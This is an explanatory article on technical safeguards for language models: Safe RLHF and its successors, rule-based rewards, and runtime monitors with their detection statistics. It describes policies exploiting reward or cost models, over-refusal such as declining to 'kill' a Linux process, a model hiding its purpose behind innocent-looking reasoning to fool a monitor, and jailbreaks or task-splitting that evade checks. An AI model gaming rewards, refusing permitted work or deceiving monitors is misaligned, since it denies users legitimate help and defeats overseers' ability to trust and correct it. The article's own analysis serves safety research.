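# Technical safeguards for language models: harm limits in training, risk detection at run time, and where both fail

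## How safeguards are trained into a model or placed around it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People use such models to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer, but a capable model can also write things that help somebody do serious harm. Developers use technical safeguards to try to prevent that. They train some safeguards into the model, so that it declines certain requests or answers them with care. Other safeguards are separate programs that run alongside the finished model, check what people ask and what the model does, and step in when something looks wrong.

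Developers filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. But the biology that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen, and a model without it would be of little use to either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of AI developers, therefore treats filtering as one layer among several. Developers rely on training and monitoring for much of the remaining protection.

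### How developers train a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment in a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which only continues text. For example, a base model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

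Developers next fine-tune the model on example questions paired with good answers. The model is still trained to predict text, but only its errors in the answer count, so it learns to respond rather than imitate the person asking. OpenAI used about 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe ChatGPT followed. Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, used about a million.

Good examples are hard to write for everything, and people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to compose an ideal one. So developers collect comparisons and train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer response A to response B:

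P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An ordinary reward model predicts which of two responses a person will prefer from the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every score would not change these predictions, so the model has no built-in line between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

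Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the language model, which is called the policy because it gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. After many rounds, the policy has moved a long way towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

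A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a strong optimiser will exploit its imperfections. Lambert mentions policies that learned to write long, confident answers that were no more helpful, or to repeat rare words that happened to raise the score. He also reproduces a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their comparison data in half and trained one reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one and kept the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's score kept rising on the first model but no longer rose on the second.

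The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

training score = reward − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The developer chooses β. If β is 0.1 and the policy has made a response a hundred times more probable than before, the deduction is 0.1 × 4.6, or 0.46 points, and the response needs at least that much extra reward to justify the change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Most training on human preferences still uses the penalty, according to Lambert, though many developers have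 dropped it when training models to reason, where the reward is less open to exploitation.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting model, rather than limiting harm. If the starting model gives dangerous answers, the penalty does nothing to discourage them.

### Putting a limit on harm into the training objective

Developers must measure harm before they can include it in the training objective. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a single score for "good response" mixes two qualities that often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. Unlike a reward model, the cost model has a meaningful zero, and responses count as unsafe if they score above it and safe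 if they score below it.

With a reward and a cost in hand, a developer can write what amounts to a constraint-based reward, a training objective that rewards helpfulness while limiting or penalising harm. How strict it is depends a great deal on how the developer writes it. Suppose a policy answers four questions and the cost model scores the answers −3, −2, −1 and +4. (The numbers here are invented.)

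A hard constraint requires every response to score zero or less, so this policy fails because of its last answer. A limit on the average requires only that the mean be zero or less. This policy's mean is −0.5, so it passes even though its last answer is dangerous.

A penalty term discourages harmful answers without forbidding them, by subtracting the harm, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harm, while a refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. With a weight of 1, the dangerous answer's reward is 9 − 4 = 5, higher than the refusal's 1. With a weight of 3, it is 9 − 12 = −3, lower than the refusal's. Whether the policy learns to refuse therefore depends on the weight the developer chooses.

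Ideally, every response would stay within the harm limit, and Dai and colleagues first wrote this as a hard constraint. They then limited average harm instead, because reinforcement learning uses only a sample of the responses a model might write, so guaranteeing that every possible response is safe is not straightforward. They enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while average harm is over the limit and falls once the limit is met.

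A weakness of limiting average harm is that very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". In that paper's experiments, a model that already met the average limit got no safer with further training against it and still had a strong tendency to produce unsafe responses. Training against a stricter limit, applied to each response, reduced the number of unsafe responses.

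Penalties are difficult to weight. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning in general, explains that a smooth penalty usually matches the original constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. In practice, people set the weight high or tune it for each problem, which can produce overly conservative behaviour. Penalties are still popular because they only require adding a term to a score. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a production setup at OpenAI that takes this approach. A content policy, a written list of permitted and forbidden content, defines which requests are unsafe. A grader, a language model that judges responses against written rules, provides the judgments used to compute a safety score, which is added to the ordinary reward during training. A large enough helpfulness score could in principle outweigh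 the safety score, so the weights need careful fitting.

### Following one exchange through a deployed system

People can bypass or undo the safeguards trained into a model. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to provide what its safeguards should withhold. For example, a model may refuse a plain request but answer it in a different wording or context. Where outsiders can train a model further, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo its safety training, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

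Developers can patch each jailbreak as they find it, but patching tends to cause over-refusal, where a model declines requests that the content policy allows. Early chat models were notorious for this. In one exchange that Lambert reprints, a user asks how to kill a Linux process, meaning stop a program, and the model declines to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert thinks the choice of training data and the instructions given to the deployed model contributed to such cases, along with the training method.

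This is why developers add runtime monitors, which score requests, responses or actions while a model is in use. In a chat application, a monitor can run at several points after a user types a question.

The earliest check is on the request itself. A guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, can read the request before the main model starts to answer. A developer can also skip this training and ask an existing language model whether the text is harmful. That takes little effort to set up, but every check uses computing time and delays the answer.

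While the main model processes a question, it produces activations, the intermediate numbers it uses to compute its answer. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. It adds almost no delay and may detect a problem even when the wording looks harmless. Developers usually have to retrain it for each new version of the model, and it may perform poorly on cases more complex than its training examples.

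A monitor can check the model's finished response before the user sees it, or a streaming classifier can score the response as the model writes it and stop it midway, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor can check that too, although a model might learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning that hides what it is doing.

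An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run code, send messages or open web pages. Its actions may cause harm before its final answer can be checked, so a monitor has to examine each command before the system carries it out.

Finally, developers can monitor the whole account. Some users split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, so the misuse can be detected only across many conversations. Finding such patterns requires developers to keep logs, which reduces everyone else's privacy.

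Developers choose separately what happens after an alarm. The system can block or alter the model's output, end the session, or hand the conversation to a different model with tighter safeguards. It can also alert a human reviewer, and the provider can close the account or, in severe cases, contact the police. The Forum describes developers matching the action to the severity of the threat, but they also have to account for how often the alarm is wrong.

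### How often a flag is right

Most monitors produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the monitor acts. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

*CT0* (2026), a paper about a model for cybersecurity, reports a test of a fast classifier on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, all in the style of jailbreaks. With the threshold at 0.3, the classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 caught more of the harmful requests (95.5%) but also wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones (16.2%).

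Recall and the false positive rate are not enough to predict how many flags will be correct, because that also depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, far better than the classifier in the test. The monitor catches 95 of the dangerous conversations but also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. Reviewing every flag for five minutes would take more than 800 hours, and automatically closing every flagged account would remove about 105 innocent customers for each guilty one.

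Test results can hide this. In *CT0*, 98.4% of the two-stage classifier's flags were correct (its precision), even though it wrongly flagged 14.8% of harmless requests. Precision was that high only because nine in ten of the test requests were harmful. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, the same recall and false positive rate would make about one flag in 16,000 correct. The true figure would be better than that, because ordinary traffic should trigger the classifier much less often than the test's harmless requests, which were made to look like jailbreaks, but the test doesn't show how much better.

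A monitor's false positive rate can also change from one group of users to another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from one public collection of chats. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the prompts in a second collection, filtered in the same way. At the scale of the example above, tripling the rate would flag 20,000 more innocent people.

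The usual solution is to check in stages. A fast monitor reads everything, and a slower, more careful one reads only what the first one flags. Suppose the second check in the example catches 95% of the dangerous conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half the flags are now correct, but overall recall drops from 95% to 90%. The slower check is practical because it runs on only about one conversation in a thousand. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, describes such a cascade with a probe at the first level and a prompted language model at the second.

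The arithmetic holds only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* (2026), which works through the statistics for automated security testing, warns that two checks built from the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second check repeats every mistake of the first, it removes none of the 10,000 false alarms.

The gain can also be modest in practice. The two-stage system in *CT0* sent uncertain cases to a slower classifier and reached 94.4% recall with 14.8% false positives. The fast classifier alone performed almost the same at the lower threshold, with a difference of three false positives among the 210 harmless requests. The slower classifier alone had somewhat higher recall, 96.7% on a smaller sample at the same false positive rate, but it had to process every request, while the two-stage system used it for about a third of them.

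## Safe RLHF and the limit on average harm

Runtime monitors deal with harmful text when somebody asks for it or a model writes it. In October 2023, Dai and colleagues at Peking University published Safe RLHF, a training method that aims to make a model less likely to write such text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against scores learned from human comparisons. Safe RLHF adds a second score, for harm, and limits its average. Several groups have since tried to fix the method's weaknesses, with mixed success.

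### Separating helpfulness from harm

Suppose someone asks a model how to become a serial killer. The model could refuse and mention the legal consequences, or it could give a complete, well-organised answer. The full answer does more of what the user asked but is more harmful, so raters who have to pick the "better" response may disagree.

Dai and colleagues, who use this example, had raters first label each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 harm categories that included violence, financial crime, privacy violations, self-harm and divisive political topics. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Raters then compared pairs of answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harm.

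Judging helpfulness and safety separately made raters somewhat more consistent. They agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% of the time on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. They still disagreed in about a third of cases, even though the group had tested about 200 candidates to choose these 70 raters. Any model trained on these judgements will reflect some of that uncertainty.

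### How the cost model gets its zero

The cost model learns from both the harm comparisons and the safe and unsafe labels. Like the reward model, it starts as a copy of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). In each copy, the last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single score.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the raters' judgements. For a pair in which raters found answer A more harmful than answer B, the cost model's loss is:

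loss = −log S(cost of A − cost of B) − log S(a × cost of A) − log S(b × cost of B)

Here S(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the formula that ordinary reward models use to turn a gap between scores into a probability. The signs a and b are +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The comparison term shrinks as A's cost rises above B's. The two label terms shrink as the costs of unsafe answers rise above zero and the costs of safe answers fall below it.

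For example, suppose A is unsafe with a cost of 2 and B is safe with a cost of −1. The comparison term is 0.05 and the label terms are 0.13 for A and 0.31 for B, so the loss is 0.49. Now add 3 to both costs. The comparison term stays at 0.05 because the gap between the costs is the same. But B, a safe answer, now has a cost of 2, so its label term rises to 2.13 and the total loss to about 2.18. The labels therefore keep zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone could not do.

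The comparisons matter too, because they show which of two unsafe answers is worse and so which way the policy should move. When Dai and colleagues instead used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, training was much less effective at making the model harmless.

### Turning a limit into a changing penalty

Safe RLHF treats training as a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy repeatedly chooses actions, each action leads to a new state, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit, and the aim is to find the highest-reward policy among those that keep every cost within its limit. In a chat model, the state is the question plus the answer so far, and each action adds a fragment of text. The reward and the cost are assigned once, when the answer is complete.

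As the previous section explained, Dai and colleagues settled for limiting the average cost rather than the cost of every answer. The Lagrangian method turns that limit into a penalty:

training objective = average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise this objective and adjusting λ to lower it. The bracket is positive when the average cost is over the limit, so λ rises, and negative when the average cost is under the limit, so λ falls until it reaches zero.

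The rule for changing λ is:

log of new λ = log of old λ + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

The step size α sets how quickly the weight reacts, and working with logarithms keeps it positive. In the first round of training, the group started λ at 1 with α at 0.01 and a limit of 0. With those settings and three invented average costs, the updates would go like this:

| Update | Average cost | Change in log λ | New λ |
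|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 0.01 × 1 × 5 = 0.050 | 1.051 |
| 2 | +3 | 0.01 × 1.051 × 3 = 0.032 | 1.085 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.01 × 1.085 × (−4) = −0.043 | 1.039 |

These small steps accumulate. In the previous section's example, a dangerous answer scored 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harm, while a refusal scored 1 and 0. The refusal gets the higher training score only when the penalty weight, λ, is above 2. If the average cost stayed at +5, λ would pass 2 at the eleventh update, and training would begin to favour the refusal.

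To keep this process steady, Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a moving average over recent answers, so that one unusual batch does not change the weight λ sharply. It also divides the combined training loss by 1 + λ, because otherwise a growing penalty would make the training steps larger as well as changing the balance between the two goals.

### Results on a small model

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, often to the same prompt. In each of three rounds of training, they collected new answers from the latest model, had raters judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also red-teamed the model and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses.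 In one kind of failure, the model declined a question about violence and then answered it.

After three rounds, the share of answers that raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the group's evaluation set. The model's Elo scores, computed from human head-to-head comparisons, also rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, those gains mean raters would prefer the new model's answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

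This is strong evidence that the method improved Alpaca-7B, especially because people labelled the answers and the result did not depend on the cost model. But the test resembled the training, because the evaluation set consisted of prompts written for the same 14 categories, unused prompts from public collections and a tenth of the red-team prompts. The 2023 test also used a small model with little earlier safety training and covered only single questions and answers, so it cannot show how well the method would work on a far larger model that holds long conversations or uses tools.

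The group also compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the results. Very low weights improved helpfulness but reduced safety, and very high ones did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better on both.

In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should be enough. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for training with a KL penalty, the best policy under an average limit is also the best policy under one particular fixed weight, provided that some policy can meet the limit with room to spare. The multiplier's practical advantage is that the developer doesn't have to know that weight in advance, whereas a developer who tries seven fixed weights could easily miss it.

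### A safe average can include dangerous answers

If 98% of a model's answers have a harm score of −1 and the other 2% have a score of +10, the average is 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 10 = −0.78. The model therefore meets a limit of zero even though one answer in 50 is seriously harmful. The average would not reach zero until the harmful answers scored 49 each.

Dai and colleagues used a limit of zero in the first round and tightened it to −3 for the other two. This model would fail the stricter limit. But if its safe answers scored −4 instead of −1, its average would drop to −3.72 and it would pass, even with the same harmful answers. A stricter average therefore doesn't rule out the safety compensation described in the previous section.

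In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a limit of zero on average harm, then scored the harm of five answers to each of 2,000 prompts. They counted the model as meeting the limit because the average score was −0.58, but the scores had a spread of 16.70. If the scores followed a bell curve, almost half of the answers would have counted as unsafe. The real distribution may have had a different shape, but with such a wide spread, we can infer very little about individual answers from an average so close to zero.

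One successor, HC-RLHF, tries to make developers more certain about the average. Safe RLHF estimates average cost from a sample, so a model could appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts for a final test. They calculate the average cost on those prompts and add a margin for sampling error:

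upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √(number of answers)

The value of t depends on how confident the developer wants to be. If the upper bound is above the limit, the procedure returns no model. During training, the method also applies a stricter limit that penalises a wide spread of costs, so the finished model is more likely to pass.

The model with 2% harmful answers would pass this final test easily. Its costs have a standard deviation of 1.54, so with 4,000 test answers and 90% confidence, the margin is only 0.03 and the upper bound is −0.75. The average is below zero, as the test requires, but 2% of the answers are still harmful. Using more test answers would shrink the margin without making any answer safer.

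The evidence for the guarantee is limited. In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, HC-RLHF never returned one whose average harm score was over the limit. The guarantee allows this failure at most 10% of the time. If the trials were independent, a method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have had about a 4% chance of no failures. The result therefore supports the guarantee, but because a failure is defined by the average, the trials don't show how often the model gave a harmful answer.

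A second experiment compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter model at five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The researchers ran each comparison only once and acknowledged that this was not enough to establish a failure rate.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) deals with the hidden harm more directly. Its method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy, such as the model before safety training. The condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, is that for every cost level c:

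share of new model's answers with cost above c ≤ share of reference model's answers with cost above c

If 1% of the reference model's answers had harm scores above 9, a new model with 2% of its answers at +10 would fail RAD's test, however safe its other answers were. Under a limit on average harm, the safer answers could offset the harmful ones. RAD can also give more weight to the most harmful answers, so a developer who cares most about rare, severe harm can make the limit stricter for them.

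However, the condition is only as strict as the reference. If 5% of the reference model's answers were at +10, a new model with 2% at +10 would satisfy it. RAD also has to estimate the distribution from sampled answers, which seldom include rare harms. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers will be missing from about 90% of batches of 100. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* claims better harmlessness than Safe RLHF and competitive helpfulness. Even if those results hold, the method is designed to ensure only that harm won't become more common than in the reference, not that it will be rare.

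In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (CS-RLHF), Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that the Lagrangian method guarantees the limit only on average over the course of training. They replace the changing multiplier with a penalty of fixed weight, which they subtract only when the average cost is over the limit. By their theorem, if rewards cannot exceed 10 and the developer will accept an average cost 0.1 over the limit, a weight of 10 / 0.1 = 100 is large enough.

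The word "certifiable" suggests more than the method delivers. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight rather than calculating it from the largest possible reward, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover the models they trained. They also say that their limit applies "in expectation (not per-sample)", meaning to the average answer. They removed the averaging over training steps but still average over answers, which hides rare harm.

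The cost scale helps a little because costs run from 0 to 1, so a very safe answer cannot earn a large negative score that cancels out a dangerous one. But if the limit on average cost were 0.05, a model could still give fully harmful answers 2% of the time, as long as its other answers had costs close to zero.

### The limit covers only the prompts used in training

Safe RLHF limits average harm over a particular collection of prompts. Dai and colleagues mixed dangerous questions with prompts unrelated to safety, and that mixture affects the average. Suppose half of the prompts are dangerous and receive answers with an average harm score of +2, while the other half are ordinary and receive answers with an average score of −3. The overall average is −0.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the answers to dangerous questions are unsafe on average. Adding more ordinary prompts would lower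 the overall average further without changing how the model answers any dangerous question.

People using the finished model won't send that same mixture of prompts. They may ask about harms that were rare in training, or word a familiar request in a new way. Red-teaming between rounds helps because it adds prompts that the current model handles badly, but it covers only the weaknesses that researchers find.

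HC-RLHF's guarantee has the same restriction. Chittepu and colleagues assume that deployment prompts follow the same distribution as training prompts, and they warn that the guarantee can weaken as language changes or users look for ways around the safeguard. This restriction is serious for a safety method because people who want harmful answers have a reason to choose prompts that the training did not cover.

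*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* reports that RAD did better than Safe RLHF on harmlessness tests that differed from its training data. This result covers only the prompts tested. RAD compares the new and reference models on the prompts it samples, so its condition may not hold on other prompts.

### Errors in the cost model

Even a limit on every answer to every prompt would limit only what the cost model measures. Dai and colleagues tested how often their cost models put an answer on the correct side of zero. The first-round model was right 95.62% of the time, the second-round model 84.54%, and the third-round model 85.88%. The later data included red-team prompts and answers from a safer policy, which were probably harder to classify. A unified cost model trained on data from all three rounds was right 85.83% of the time, misclassifying about one answer in seven. They used it to compare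 finished models, not to train them.

The cost model's error rate on a fixed test set can underestimate how often it errs during training. The policy tries many answers, and training makes those with high reward and low cost more common. If the cost model mistakenly scores a harmful but useful answer below zero, that answer gets the full helpfulness reward without adding to the penalty, so training makes it and similar misjudged answers more common. The previous section described the same over-optimisation for reward models. Retraining the cost model on the latest policy's answers, as the group did each round, can catch some of these errors before they spread.

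Safe RLHF's cost model can also rate harmless responses as unsafe, which can make a model trained on its scores too cautious. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model scored this response 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also scored a refusal to help someone obtain government data at 0.70, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". A policy trained against scores like these could learn to avoid certain words or topics, whether or not the answer is harmful.

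They blame the comparisons used to train the cost model. Six answers to one question produce 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so they argue the comparisons can overwhelm the labels. A safe answer might then get a positive cost just because it was slightly worse than another safe answer.

This explanation doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, in which every comparison comes with two label terms, so 15 comparisons would come with 30. When a safe answer's cost reaches zero, its label pulls the cost down at least as strongly as a comparison with a lower-scoring answer pushes it up. The lock-picking error more likely comes from what the model learned about language than from the number of comparisons.

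CS-RLHF instead trains the cost model only on safe and unsafe labels. Pandit and colleagues report about 92% agreement with human judgements, and human evaluators preferred their trained policy to the alternatives in about 60% of comparisons. But they measured agreement on their own collection of examples, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 85.83% for Safe RLHF. They also label any answer that could assist misuse as unsafe, regardless of why the user asked. This simplifies labelling but could push a model towards refusing legitimate questions. Their success with labels alone seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a classifier's score made a poor training signal. The two groups used different data and penalties, so the conflict is unresolved.

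HC-RLHF instead trains its cost model only on comparisons. As with an ordinary reward model, comparisons alone don't tie a score of zero to what raters considered safe. The final test behind HC-RLHF's guarantee can therefore show with high confidence that the average cost is below zero, but not that zero is the right threshold for safety.

Direct evidence of a policy exploiting a cost model is harder to find. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue that Safe RLHF can emphasise the harm score so much that the model becomes overly cautious. They used Safe RLHF to train three newer models. As one would expect from an over-cautious model, GPT-4o gave the Mistral-7B version a high score for harmlessness (8.47) but a lower score for helpfulness (3.40) than it gave four other methods (4.73 to 4.97).

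On Llama-3.1-8B, however, Safe RLHF ranked second of the five methods for both helpfulness (5.94) and harmlessness. The problem on Mistral may therefore have come from unsuitable training settings rather than the method itself. Liang and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, and we can't tell from their scores alone whether the model exploited the cost model or training simply went badly.

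### Cheaper ways to apply the same limit

Safe RLHF requires a developer to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy, and to keep them in memory during reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a simpler technique that trains the language model straight from comparisons. It works because the change in an answer's probability can stand in for a reward:

implied reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt

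The constant cancels out when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so the developer never needs to calculate it.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses this to reduce the number of trained models from three to two. The method first trains a model on helpfulness comparisons and uses its probabilities as the reward. It then trains the final model on harm comparisons, with a Lagrange multiplier balancing helpfulness against harm. An earlier method, SACPO, also needs only two models, but the developer must know the best multiplier beforehand.

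This saves memory but does not change the limit on average harm. The basic guarantees that Du and colleagues prove also depend on how well the training comparisons cover the relevant prompts and answers. A second version of the method collects new comparisons during training to remove that dependence. Du and colleagues report a state-of-the-art balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, though they say one variant of SACPO performed comparably in experiments.

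LARA, the 2026 method from Chittepu and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost when the model answers. In its best-performing form, the model writes several complete answers to each prompt, and the system selects the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. The developer finds λ beforehand using a small set of prompts. Raising λ never increases the average cost of the selected answers, so a simple search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. A developer could therefore change the limit without retraining the model, but the model would have to generate several answers for every prompt.

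The limit is still an average, so a cost weight λ that is correct for the average can still lead the system to select a dangerous answer to a particular question. Suppose the system is choosing between a dangerous answer with reward 9 and cost 4, and a safe one with reward 3 and cost −2. For one model, the group's search gave a λ of 0.6. The dangerous answer then scores 9 − 0.6 × 4 = 6.6 and the safe answer scores 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2, so the system selects the dangerous answer. With a λ of 2, the scores would be 1 and 7, and it would select the safe one.

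LARA also depends on the prompts used to set λ. Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the search on resampled sets of prompts and using one of the higher values of λ, but they do not prove that this is enough.

They tested LARA on 1,024 prompts with 3-billion-parameter models, and Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Changing λ made little difference to LARA's results when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, but it clearly changed the scores from separate reward and cost models. The group attributes this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if LARA had lowered the cost score without making the answers much less harmful. Human ratings would help to show which explanation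 is right.

### Evidence from larger models and major developers

The experiments with HC-RLHF and LARA used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, apart from one LARA check on a model with 8 billion. That check confirmed that the search for λ still met the average limit, but it did not compare LARA with Safe RLHF. These models are much smaller and less capable than the leading systems of 2026, and a more capable policy may be better at finding answers that a cost model scores incorrectly.

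There is also little evidence that a major developer has used an explicit harm limit. Chittepu and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, as using a safety model as a constraint, but elsewhere in the same paper they list it among systems that combine two reward models by rule of thumb. Dai and colleagues describe it as relying on manually adjusted weights, which would make it closer to a fixed penalty than to Safe RLHF. OpenAI has published two methods that combine the scores differently. Its rule-based rewards add a safety score to the ordinary reward, and the safe-completions training for GPT-5 multiplies helpfulness by safety.

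## OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, a grader checks each answer against written rules during training, and the results go straight into the reward. Safe RLHF instead learns what counts as harmful from raters' judgements of individual answers. A company that runs a chatbot usually has a written policy on harmful content and revises it from time to time. Each revision can make earlier judgements out of date, and collecting new ones is slow and expensive. Rule-based rewards avoid much of this work.

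Mu and colleagues also wanted closer control over how a model refuses. In one of their experiments, some raters ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The instructions left room for the raters' own assumptions, and a model trained on their rankings could have learned to give the US number regardless of where the user lived.

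### Earlier systems with written rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used written rules to train a chatbot called Sparrow. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked people to talk the model into breaking one rule at a time. They used the results to train a reward model that predicts whether an answer breaks a given rule. After reinforcement learning, people got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of these conversations. People had to annotate more than 14,000 conversations for this method, by Mu and colleagues' count.

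Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human judgements of harm with those of a language model. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them general, and drew one at random for each pair of answers. A language model picked the less harmful answer under that principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. Models trained against this reward model for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

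Mu and colleagues objected that a general principle leaves the definition of harm to the grading model. They kept the AI grader but gave it much narrower questions, and they fed its answers directly into the reward instead of training another reward model on them.

### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

The method starts with a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns each category a response type. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for people who may harm themselves, acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods of self-harm. For everything else, the model should comply. For example, the model should give a hard refusal to a request for malware, but it should classify a hateful sentence when asked, because the user isn't requesting new hateful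 content.

The researchers then broke the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. "Refuses" means the answer says the model can't comply, and "judgmental" means it criticises the user or the request. They found that language models are more accurate when answering narrow questions like these than when rating an answer against a long policy.

For each proposition, the grader reads the conversation, a description of the policy and a few examples, and must answer "yes" or "no". The system converts the grader's probabilities for those two words into a probability that the proposition is true.

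Rules then rank the possible answers for each response type. For a hard refusal, the best answer contains only an apology and a refusal. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with forbidden content ranks last. For a permitted request, a full answer ranks highest and a refusal is unacceptable. The rules sort answers into five classes, from ideal to disallowed, and the system calculates the probability that an answer belongs to each class.

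### Combining the answers into a reward

The total reward is a weighted sum added to the ordinary helpfulness score:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the probability of a proposition or a class, and each w is its weight. For requests that call for a hard refusal, the sum has 20 terms, 15 for propositions and five for classes.

Suppose a user asks for malicious code and the policy requires a hard refusal. To keep the example short, use only three propositions, with weights of +2 for "refuses", −1 for "judgmental" and −3 for "complies", and assume the grader is certain about all of them. (These numbers are invented.)

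| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answer | 2.0 | −3 | −1.0 |
| Plain refusal | 0.5 | +2 | 2.5 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.6 | +2 − 1 = +1 | 1.6 |

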